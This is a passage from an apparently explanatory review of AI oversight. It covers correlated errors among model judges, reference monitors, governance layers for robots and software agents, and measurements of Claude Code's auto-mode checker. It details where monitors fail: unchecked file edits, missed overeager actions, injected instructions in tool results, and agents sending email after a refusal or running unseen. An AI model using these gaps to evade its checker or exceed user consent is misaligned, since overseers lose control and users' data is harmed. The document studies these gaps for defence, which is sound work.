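Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested actual judgements. They first needed a measure of similarity that does not rise merely because two models are both accurate. Theirs compares the observed agreement between two models, *c*<sub>obs</sub>, with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, *c*<sub>exp</sub>:

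κ<sub>p</sub> = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. The calculation uses the probability each model assigns to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Nine judge models marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of that correlation could reflect real quality, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's,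 even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. The researchers note that these are correlations and that they did not test whether making a model less similar improved its judgements.

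Those models are now old, but newer ones appear to share more errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. They were right about 92% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so two such judges would both be wrong on roughly 5% of pairs instead of 0.6%.

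Part of this correlation may come from wrong labels in the benchmark, since every accurate judge will appear to fail on a mislabeled pair. When Hossain and colleagues corrupted up to 10% of the labels, the correlation among ten judges (five small open models with two prompts each) hardly changed, but those judges were already wrong on more than a third of pairs. Bad labels would make up a much larger share of the apparent errors of judges that are right 92% of the time. A correlation of 0.56 is therefore better treated as a warning than as a precise estimate for agents and their checkers, particularly since the judges compared answers and did not approve actions.

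Larger panels help less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics to convert *k* correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) ρ̄]

where ρ̄ is the average correlation between pairs of judges. The panel had nine judges from seven model families, and the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With ρ̄ = 0.391, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never bring the panel above 1/ρ̄, or about 2.6.

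The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of these items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two further datasets, the best single judge clearly beat the panel. An answer counts as wrong here if it disagrees with the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are debatable. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to label online products, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they outperformed every individual judge.

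### Preference within a model family

A judge may also favour the style of a related model, meaning one that the same developer built from related designs and data, even when the judge would not make the same mistake itself. This preference would persist in a new conversation, unlike the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues found, which arises from the layout of the conversation and mostly disappears in a new one.

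A judge's bias toward its own model family is easy to mismeasure. If a Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers, those answers may simply be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Models from four open families compared answers in 9,312 trials, with each pair shown in both orders, and no judge rated its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave the same answers 54.4% on average, a difference of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, mainly because Qwen's answers were stronger.

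Controlling for human judgements of quality did not reduce the judges' preference for text from their own model family. Familiarity seems to explain much of this preference. Text from their own family was easier for the judges to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity caused the preference.

Other results are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found no family preference in Llama or Mistral models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own family's medical answers 1.27 places higher out of eight than outside judges did, but that average includes answers the judge had written itself. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most judges favoured themselves and their relatives even when the marking criteria were objective, though a majority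 vote across five families helped. But *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such preference when GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 marked each other's answers under a rubric. Each judge's average scores for the two sets of answers differed by at most 0.012. The experiment used only one model from each family, so it cannot distinguish preference for a family from preference for a particular model.

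An agent can also be related to its checker through its training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how far judges favoured models trained on text that other models had generated. The measured bias was 23.6% when the judge had generated the training text, 8.9% when another model from the same series had, and 2.8% when the text came from a different series in the same family. Choosing a checker from a different developer may therefore help less than expected if the agent learned from text that the checker's model wrote.

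These are mostly preferences between pieces of prose. A tool call that deletes a file has little style for a judge to recognise, so a checker's preference for its own model family probably matters more when it reviews code or reads the agent's explanation. Blind spots that the checker and agent share about what is dangerous would matter whether the checker is reviewing tool calls, code or explanations.

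### Which differences help

Changing the prompt or the random seed does little to make judges' errors more independent. Kohli found the same lack of independence across three prompts and two settings for randomness, and when the judges reasoned step by step. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of one model that differed only in their random seed, and adding the second copy to a panel helped about as much as adding a tenth of an independent judge.

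There is better evidence for using a checker with different training. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models from several open families on nine benchmarks, having them check solutions to logic, mathematics and knowledge problems. It measured the gain from a checker as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. If 60% of all answers are right but 75% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and usually largest when the checker came from another family. The more a checker's own solutions resembled those it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Training for reasoning made Qwen models better at checking other families' answers but more likely to accept their own wrong ones. Song's follow-up, described earlier, is consistent with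 this, since a review by a second model added more than another review by the first.

Choosing a checker from a different developer does not reliably produce different errors. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. In *SynthAVE*, however, the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Model family seems to matter in some tasks and hardly at all in others, so developers need to measure the overlap in errors on the agent's own task.

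Giving the checker different evidence from the agent's can help even when the two judge similarly, because good judgement can't make up for a missing fact. Wu and Gong's checker, for example, consulted company records that the agent never saw. Anthropic improved its own checker mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and it then caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a hidden test set. Neither result directly measures how closely the checker's errors correlate with the agent's.

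Checking with a different method can help when checking is easier than doing the task. Lu and colleagues found larger gains for Sudoku and mathematics than for factual questions, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered. A fixed spending limit differs even more from the agent's method because it does not depend on a language model's reading of the case. It will still miss whatever its author overlooked, which may be something the people who trained the agent also overlooked.

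### When a weaker checker adds more

Suppose the agent misses 10% of dangerous actions. If a checker also misses 10%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the agent's, the two together miss 5.5%. If a checker misses half of all dangerous actions, but its errors are independent of the agent's, the two together miss 5%. The weaker checker adds more here because it catches a larger share of the actions the agent misses.

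Hossain and colleagues tested models on RewardBench and found that leading models were wrong on about 11% of pairs on average, and five small open models on about 34%. The errors of small and leading models had a correlation of only 0.07. Putting these averages into the formula for joint failure suggests that a second leading model from another developer would repeat about 48% of the first one's errors, and a small model about 43%. The small model would therefore catch slightly more errors, but it would also wrongly object to the first model's correct answer on about 29% of all pairs, compared with about 6% for the second leading model.

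Accuracy also depends on how the system combines the verdicts. In a majority vote, weak judges can outvote a strong one that is right. On RewardBench, the three leading judges reached 93.3% by majority, but a mixed panel of six leading and five small models reached 91.5%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of answers, the individual judges were closer in accuracy and the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The introduction says the mixed panel was the most accurate overall, but the paper's results support this only for PKU-SafeRLHF.

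A weaker checker is therefore most useful when it rarely repeats the agent's errors, it can pause an action without winning a vote, and the pause is a small inconvenience compared with the harm it might prevent. A mistaken objection to deleting a production database takes up a few minutes of somebody's time. If the same checker objected to 29% of routine file edits, users would soon switch it off.

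## Whether every consequential action reaches the checker

The third premise is that every consequential action reaches the checker and that the agent cannot tamper with the checker. Security engineers worked out what this requires long before language models existed.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported on behalf of an expert panel that no system on the market could do this safely. Designers had assumed that violations would be accidental, so existing controls only limited the effects of errors. A hostile user who could write programs on the machine might change the operating system and suspend its controls.

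The panel's answer became known as the reference monitor, a component between users' programs and everything those programs might read or change. It compares each attempted access with a list of what the user may do. It must run on every access, the programs it controls must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If some accesses skip the monitor, a hostile program can use the unchecked route and an ordinary program may take it by accident. If a program can rewrite the list of permissions, the monitor still checks every access, but against rules the program may have changed. Keeping the monitor small lets people verify that it checks every access, resists tampering and applies the rules correctly. The alternative was to hire "tiger teams" to try to break into the system. Anderson was sceptical of this approach because, although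 every known team had succeeded, a team that failed would have left the system's security unknown.

An agent with command-line access is in roughly the same position as Anderson's programmer. It can write and run its own programs, and a prompt injection can turn it to a hostile purpose.

When the checker is itself a large model, a governance layer can still run on every action and resist direct tampering. Both properties depend mainly on the software around the model, such as the program that intercepts tool calls and the system that holds the tools' credentials, and this software can be small and conventional. But the model itself cannot meet the requirement that a checker be small. Nobody can determine how it will respond to every input by inspecting billions of weights, so its owners have to test samples, which has the same limits as using a tiger team. Tampering is also harder to rule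 out with a model, because text in its input may change the verdict without any change to the software.

It therefore makes sense to keep the software that enforces verdicts separate from the model that produces them. Engineers can then verify that no action takes effect without a verdict, though not that every verdict is right.

### A governance layer for robots

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, apply this separation to agents that control robots. The agent makes plans but cannot operate the robot directly. Instead, it requests one of several registered capabilities, such as navigation or grasping. Each capability has a machine-readable description of its preconditions, permissions, risk and means of reversal. The governance layer then has five functions:

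1. Admission establishes whether the current environment permits the capability at all.
2. The policy check compares the particular request with limits on force, speed, location and so on. It can allow the request, deny it, refer it to a person or modify it.
3. Execution monitoring compares sensor readings with the policy while the robot is moving.
4. Recovery and rollback respond to a failure by trying again, returning the robot to a safe state or stopping it.
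5. Human override lets a person approve an action in advance, interrupt it or take control.

In the paper's example, a robot fetches an object from a workspace it shares with people. The policy check reduces the force of its grasp. When somebody walks into the area, the monitor pauses the robot until the person leaves. The checkers for software agents described so far mostly perform only the equivalent of admission and the policy check. A robot needs more because its surroundings can change after approval, and nobody can undo a collision.

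Qin and colleagues also prove a proposition about complete mediation. Suppose that the robot's controls receive commands only through admission followed by the policy check. Then every request *r* that reaches the controls satisfies

Admit(*r*) = true and Check(*r*) ∈ {allow, modify}

The proof is by contradiction. If a request reached the controls without both approvals, it must have come through this channel, the only one that leads to them. But admission stops every request it rejects, and the policy check forwards only those it allows or modifies, so a request lacking either approval could not have reached the controls.

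The proof is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption of a single channel. The design stipulates that channel, whereas the owner of a real robot would have to ensure that no debugging port, manual controller or forgotten credential bypasses it. The proof also assumes that the policy contains no contradictions and covers every registered capability and environment, and that both checks work as specified. It doesn't imply that the checks' verdicts are right.

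To confirm this empirically, the researchers audited their simulation's decision logs and found no request that had reached the controls without both approvals. However, the governance layer wrote those logs, so a command that bypassed the layer might not appear in them. Comparing the layer's log with one kept at the destination is more convincing. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, gives a small example. In one task, an outside gate refused an agent's attempt seven times and logged the refusals, and the log of the simulated service behind the gate contained no trace of the attempt.

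### What the robot simulation measured

Qin and colleagues tested their layer on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base, running 1,000 randomised trials for each combination of method and task. Half of the trials contained an unauthorised action, and the rest contained a disturbance during execution, such as excessive force or a person coming too close. Two of the five baselines imitated AutoRT and RoboGuard, published systems that screen a robot's plans before it carries them out.

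| Method | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Violations detected during execution | Unsafe execution continued | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Static rules before execution | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each capability | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
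| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

Filtering before execution worked equally well in the full layer and in the two filters modelled on earlier systems. All three used the same admission and policy checks, so a large difference was unlikely. The RoboGuard-style filter added a second, stricter pass, but this did not change the interception rate.

Across 1,000 decisions, the full layer let through 17 of 507 unauthorised actions and blocked none of the authorised ones. Those 17 actions went through both checks and received the wrong verdict, which illustrates the proposition's limits. The researchers attribute the lack of false alarms to the simulation's unusually clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and they expect some false alarms in real use.

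The full layer's advantage therefore comes from what happens after execution begins, but the researchers built much of that result into the simulation. They set in advance the probability that its monitor detects a violation, from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the environment. The average setting was 0.6, and the measured detection rate was 61.3%. Qin and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and respond by varying the setting from 0 to 1. Over that range, detection rose from 0% to 96.4%, and unsafe continuation fell from 79.6% to 0%. These results show how much a good monitor would help, but the simulation doesn't test whether one that good can be built.

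The detection rate was lowest, at 24.8%, when a person came too close to the robot. The monitor responds to a person's proximity only in the environment designated as shared with people. This avoids needless stops elsewhere but leaves a person unprotected if the designation is wrong.

None of the baselines gave the agent the same rules and asked it to apply them, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of separation. The nearest comparison put checks inside each of the robot's skills rather than in the agent's reasoning. These checks intercepted no more violations than the static rules, which missed those that depend on context, such as entry into a forbidden zone. The full layer's higher interception rate may therefore come from better rules rather than from their location. The simulation also injected the violations, so it does not measure how often an agent that knew the rules would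 have attempted them.

The experiment by Shang and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer because it compares outside checkers with an agent that had read the policy. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also compares written rules with an outside gate, but its agents seldom attempted anything forbidden. With neutral instructions and no gate, they crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. None did with the gate in place, though it refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. So few attempts make the two hard to compare, and the study's formal result is "no verdict" throughout.

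### Where an outside layer does not fit

Qin and colleagues describe several cases in which they would not use an external layer. A controller that adjusts a motor more than a thousand times a second, or a reflex that avoids a collision, may not have time to wait for an external check. The checks took under a microsecond in simulation, but the researchers estimate that each message between the components of a real robot would add 100 to 500 microseconds. Safety for such fast actions should be built into the controller or the hardware.

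Some robots use a single learned model that turns camera images directly into continuous movement. They make no separate requests that a checker could approve or refuse, so it could only impose general limits, such as on speed or area of movement. A robot that performs one task in a well-understood place may also benefit too little from a checker to justify the overhead.

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) give similar advice for software in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*. They consider checks inside the agent's own process simpler, faster and sufficient if the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, operates within one organisation's systems and never has to prove its conduct to an outsider. This concession carries some weight because they work at Aurite AI, which is developing a commercial governance layer.

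### Letting fixed rules reach the verdict

A governance layer can use a language model but leave the decision to fixed rules. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) creates a record for each proposed tool call. Software fills in some fields directly, such as whether the task permits the tool and whether an earlier approval is still outstanding. The model fills in fields that require reading, such as whether an email address came from the user or from an untrusted web page, and must choose from a fixed list of values. Fixed rules then allow or deny the call.

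These rules have three layers. Task permissions limit the agent to the tools and resources its task needs. Hard invariants apply to every task and can, for example, forbid the agent from sending data out on the basis of untrusted content. Procedural obligations require a further condition to be met in doubtful cases, such as when the source of a parameter is uncertain.

Because each field has a limited number of values, software can analyse all possible records. Before deployment, a program called Z3 searches for a record *r* and a verdict *v* that the policy *P* permits but that break a safety requirement *A*:

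∃ *r*, *v*: *P*(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬*A*(*r*, *v*)

The policy needs revision if Z3 finds such a pair, and is ready for deployment if Z3 proves that none exists for any of the requirements. This gives the rules the kind of complete analysis that Anderson wanted.

The proof does not cover the model that fills in the record. If the model labels an attacker's address as the user's, the rules can authorise a harmful message even when they are applied correctly. ActGov also has a field for whether the target matches the intended one, but for the cancelled job, someone or something would still have to work out what the user meant. If a checker leaves the whole verdict to a model, it can consider details that no field covers, but there are then no separate rules to analyse.

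Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models on two benchmarks that contain prompt injections. On AgentDyn, whose tasks often require the agent to take targets from outside material, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded (about two in 280), compared with 3.6% to 11.1% without a defence. On the more structured AgentDojo, none of the roughly 315 attacks per model succeeded, compared with 3.1% to 6.9% without a defence.

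DeepSeek-v4-pro also completed fewer legitimate tasks. Its success rate on AgentDyn without attacks fell from 76.7% to 60.0%, though Qwen3.6-flash's stayed at 66.7%. When the rules had been developed on a different benchmark, AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10.0% of AgentDyn tasks. No attack succeeded in that test, but people would soon stop using an agent that completes so few tasks.

People reviewed the rules in the main experiment. When language models developed the rules automatically from a quarter of the cases, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed between 28.3% and 53.3% of the AgentDyn tasks, depending on which model had drafted the rules. Fixed rules therefore move much of the difficulty from judging each action to writing the policy.

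ActGov and the robot framework share an important limitation. Zhang and colleagues assume that ActGov checks every action before it can have an outside effect, and that an attacker cannot change the enforcement layer. Their low attack rates show how well the check works when every consequential action reaches it, but are not evidence that every such action does so in a real system.

### Gaps in a deployed permission gate

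In Claude Code's auto mode, a model decides whether to allow an action, but only if the action reaches it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this mode on work much like the cancelled job. They wrote 128 prompts that asked the agent to delete old code branches, cancel cluster jobs, restart unhealthy services or delete stored files. The prompts varied in how specific the instruction was, how many targets it could cover and whether it involved important production systems.

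For each prompt, the researchers used the ticket number, owner and environment to define which targets the user had authorised. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covered only that user's job under that ticket, even though other jobs had similar names. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in isolated containers and extracted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus then used the list of authorised targets to judge whether each action was safe.

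| | Dangerous and allowed | Dangerous and blocked | Harmless and allowed | Harmless and blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that the checker examined | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 |
| File edits that it did not examine | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Total | 115 | 27 | 89 | 22 |

Auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81.0%, 95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Of those 115, 51 (44%) were file edits that the checker never examined. Among the actions it did examine, the checker missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

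The overall miss rate depends on the share of dangerous actions that reach the checker, *c*, and the checker's miss rate on those actions, *m*:

overall miss rate = (1 − *c*) + *c* × *m*

Here *c* was 64.1% and *m* was 70.3%, so 35.9% of the dangerous actions got through because nothing checked them and another 45.1% because the checker allowed them. If the checker had examined every edit and judged edits as well as it judged other actions, the overall miss rate would have fallen only to 70.3%. In Ji and colleagues' data, poor judgement contributed more to the misses than the coverage gap, which they call their most consequential finding.

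The gap follows from the decision to exempt edits inside the project folder from checking and rely on version control instead. That makes sense for source code, but much less for a file that controls running jobs or stored data. The agent used whichever available tool would do the job, and Ji and colleagues do not think it was trying to evade the checker. Designers who want complete mediation therefore need to classify actions by their effects, since the same tool can fix a spelling mistake or delete someone's data.

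*Shall We Approve?* (2026) found the same exemption in a later version of Claude Code. It also affects more people now, because auto mode has become the default for interactive sessions on every subscription plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode made little difference to the outcome in this test. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 without any permission checks. Each prompt ran only once per condition, so the difference could be due to chance. Only tasks that involved restarting services improved, with safe completions rising from 43.8% to 59.4%.

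On tasks that involved production systems, the checker's miss rate was somewhat lower than on less important systems (74.7% compared with 88.1%), but its false-alarm rate was almost four times as high (34.8% compared with 9.2%). The checker had some of its better results on job cancellation, where it still allowed 17 of 32 dangerous actions and blocked 6 of 57 harmless ones.

The checker also missed a larger share of dangerous actions when the prompt named a single target (94.4%) than when it covered a wide range (77.6%). It may be more likely to flag commands that affect many things at once. This evidence is weak because the mix of tasks differed between the two groups. The reported confidence intervals also overlap, although the paper states that they do not.

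The 81% miss rate comes from a test in which Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so it is not an estimate for ordinary use. They warn against comparing it directly with the 17% that Anthropic measured on real cases of overreach. They tested one agent model and the checker as it was in April 2026. The labels are also uncertain, since a human reviewer agreed with Claude Opus on only 44 of 50 sampled actions. Reversing the six disputed labels barely changes the miss rate, but the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels.

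### Protecting the layer from the agent

Oswal and Cadeddu consider checks inside the agent's process the weakest arrangement, because a fault in the process can disable the checks along with everything else. The same team also maintains both the agent and the checks, under the same pressure to deliver. Their own system runs the checker as a separate service. The agent receives a short-lived credential based on properties of the running program that the agent cannot choose. The checker relies on the identity proved by the network connection and ignores any identity the agent claims in its message. It also consults a stop switch on every request, so an operator can halt an agent before its next authorised action.

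Even this arrangement may depend on the agent's cooperation. In the paper's worked example, the agent asks for permission to send an email and the service returns its decision to the agent, "which proceeds or does not". If the agent's process also holds the password for the mail server, it can still send the email after a refusal. To make the refusal binding, the owner can keep the password in the governance layer and have that layer send the message, or make the mail server reject any message without a valid approval. ActGov and the robot framework both follow this principle by forwarding a request only after it passes the checks.

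The people who configure the system can also weaken it. Claude Code lets organisations add hooks, which are programs that can check a tool call before it runs. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* notes that an administrator who centrally applies the setting that disables all hooks also disables the organisation's own. Anyone who controls such a setting is therefore part of the governance layer, whether or not they work on safety.

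Checking every action of the known agents still misses any agent the owner doesn't know about. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that anyone who can call a model's programming interface can create an agent, and an agent that never contacts the governance layer is invisible to it. To find such agents, they suggest comparing sources such as program code, records of what is running and lists of issued credentials. A running program that holds a credential but appears in no known code deserves immediate attention. Their company has built a tool that searches code for agents, but has not yet connected it to the live system.

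An owner must also decide what happens when the checker breaks down. Letting actions proceed without it removes all protection during an outage, while blocking them stops every agent that depends on it. Oswal and Cadeddu choose to stop the agents, as do Qin and colleagues, who concede that this can cause failures in time-critical work. A checker whose failure stops the agents must therefore be as reliable as the most important system it governs, or its users will have a good reason to bypass it.

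### Who governs the layer's own automation

A governance layer usually contains its own automation. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, internal agents process audit records, deliver evidence to customers and reconcile identity data. These agents have privileged access to customers' data, so an unchecked error in one could do more harm than an error in an ordinary agent.

The company's internal agents go through the same credential service and permission checker as its customers' agents, and are covered by the same stop switch and audit record. Internal actions have a separate set of rules, so a customer's policy cannot accidentally authorise one. The checker accepts a request for an internal action only if the connection proves that the request came from an internal agent.

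Using the same checker for internal agents and customers' agents removes a privileged exception, but Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that it does not make the controls correct. A fault in the shared checker would affect both groups of agents, so someone outside the system needs a way to examine the checker. Customers can export the signed audit record and verify it with an independent tool. An operator who controlled both the database and the signing keys could still rewrite the record, but anyone with an earlier copy could detect the change.

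The paper describes a design used in a few private pilots and reports no measured reduction in harm. One of the system's verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The status report depended on the absence of an error, so a disconnected verifier looked the same as a working one. An owner could detect this kind of failure by regularly submitting a harmless test action that the policy forbids and raising an alarm whenever no refusal comes back.

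## What actions alone do not show

The fourth premise is that the checker has enough information to distinguish bad actions from acceptable ones. A checker can examine every action and still be unable to determine why the agent is taking it. Claude Code's auto mode is a useful case because Anthropic deliberately withheld much of the available evidence from the checker and published its reasons and results.

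### What auto mode's checker receives

In the original design, which Anthropic described in March 2026, the checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removed the agent's prose, including its descriptions of its own tool calls, and everything the tools had returned. If the agent tried to delete a code branch, the checker could read the command but not the agent's explanation or the list of branches the agent had chosen from.

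Anthropic withheld the agent's prose from the checker so that the agent could not argue for its actions. An agent that has guessed which files are its own may write that they are definitely its own, and a checker that reads this may believe it. Anthropic withheld tool results because prompt injections usually arrive through them, and a checker that never receives a web page cannot read text planted in it. Anthropic also argues that the checker rarely needs to know about the injection. If a file contains instructions to send the project's passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to do so, the checker can object without having read the file. The agent does read tool results, so a separate program scans them first and adds a warning if something looks like an injection.

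Anthropic compared this design with two others. When the checker also received the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions, where the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user would have approved. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. When the checker received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic gave no figures for either alternative. The fuller version added prose and tool results together, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them made the checker worse.

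The checker is instructed to judge an action by its real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the checker has to evaluate the script's contents. It must treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it must not treat a question such as "can we fix this?" as permission to make the fix.

### The March 2026 results

The checker worked in two passes. In the first, a model gave a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. The second pass ran only on flagged calls, and the same model reasoned step by step about whether to block them.

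| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass cut false alarms from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 calls, which probably made the product usable. It also raised the miss rate on real overeager actions by about ten percentage points.

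The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure but also the least certain. It represents nine missed actions out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may be harder for a checker to notice too. The synthetic set is large enough for a narrow interval, about 4% to 7%, but it measures performance on generated attacks rather than an agent's ordinary mistakes.

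In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, the user might have said "clean up the PR", referring to a set of proposed changes, without mentioning a force-push, a command that overwrites a project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once, and the checker treated that as permission for the next one. The second pass may have let more through because a model that reasons about whether the user consented has more chances to find something that resembles consent. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

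Unclear consent may not be the whole explanation. Ji and colleagues, whose test of auto mode produced much higher miss rates, varied how explicitly the user asked for the action. The user named the job to cancel in the clearest prompts and remarked that a stale job "could use attention" in the vaguest. The miss rate did not rise steadily as the prompts became vaguer. It was 80.8% for the clearest prompts, 72.7% for the next clearest and 87.8% for the vaguest. The agent presumably learned which jobs existed, and whose they were, from tool results that the checker never received, and clearer wording would not have given the checker those facts. This evidence is weak because the miss rates include file edits that bypassed the checker.

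### Facts that the action leaves out

In each row of the table, the checker might receive the same tool call in both cases.

| What the checker does not know | An acceptable case | A harmful case |
|---|---|---|
| Where a value came from | The agent looked up the path of the folder it is deleting | The agent guessed the path |
| The state of the world | A command resets a project in which everything is saved | The same command erases a day of unsaved work |
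| The scope of consent | By "old branches" the user meant the shared copies too | The user meant only the copies on their own computer |
| The agent's aim | The agent sends a log to an outside service to diagnose a fault | The agent sends it there because a web page told it to |
| The cumulative effect | The agent places one $9,000 order | The agent places its twentieth $9,000 order that day |

A checker could have all the information in one row without having any from another. For example, it could confirm that the agent had looked up a path correctly but have no information about whether the user wanted the folder deleted.

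Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published when the feature launched, warned that the checker might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if the agent lacked context about its environment. Much of what Anthropic has since added concerns the environment. Claude Code now runs its own status check before a command that could discard unsaved work, and passes the result to the checker. The checker also reads the project's instruction file. An organisation's own software can attach a note to a tool's result, and the checker receives that note as information from the application. But tool calls that only look something up no longer reach the checker. According to Anthropic's current documentation, requests that Claude Code itself sends to the checker still leave out tool results.

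Owners can also tell the checker in plain language which repositories, storage locations and internet domains the organisation trusts, and which systems count as production. Without this information, the checker trusts only the working folder and the remote repositories already connected to that folder. Claude Code ignores any of these settings inside the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise include its own exceptions.

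Most of these additions come from software or from the owner, so the agent cannot influence them by how it describes its actions. The two models are still partly linked, because both read the instruction file. If the file wrongly describes a production database as a test system, both the agent and the checker may treat the database as a test system.

Withholding tool results still leaves the checker without some relevant evidence. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the checker considers whether a repository is public or private before the agent sends code there, since the same command can be routine in one case and a leak in the other. But if the agent runs a command to find out whether a repository is public, the checker can receive the command without the result. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the evidence has to be something the checker can read, such as a user message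 describing the repository as public. Otherwise, the checker treats the repository as private unless its name or host suggests something else.

More context cut the checker's miss rate across all of Apollo Research's synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%, although in the hidden part of the test the checker then missed about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught.

When the record does not show where a value came from, Anthropic sometimes requires the agent to state the value. For example, the checker blocks a forced deletion if the target is a variable that nothing in the record defines. The agent can then repeat the command with the full path written out. This allows the checker to evaluate the target, but it still cannot determine how the agent arrived at that path.

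Anthropic has also tightened the rules on consent. An approval must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" does not clear a block, but an approval that also names the branch can. Each approval covers one action unless the user says it covers later ones too. By contrast, if the user says "don't push", the checker blocks pushes until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent decides that some condition for lifting it has been met. However, the checker finds the limit by rereading the conversation and may lose it when Claude Code summarises older messages, so a user who needs a guarantee has to write a fixed rule.

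These rules ask users to be more precise, which makes their consent easier to read. They should help with the typical miss from March, but Anthropic's August figures don't include a new miss rate for real overeager actions, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### When the agent and the overseer each know something

Even an overseer who reads the entire record may not know something that only the agent has observed, and the agent may not know what the overseer wants. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models this situation as a game between an AI agent and a human supervisor.

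The agent has private information, ω, about how its proposed action is likely to turn out. The human has private preferences, θ, over the possible outcomes. The agent can act immediately or ask first. If it asks, the human can either trust the proposal or oversee it, which in the simplest version means stopping it. Both receive the same payoff, less a cost for asking and possibly another for overseeing. The expected value of the proposed action is

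*f*(θ, ω) = Σ<sub>*o*</sub> *O*<sub>ω</sub>(*o*) × *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*o*)

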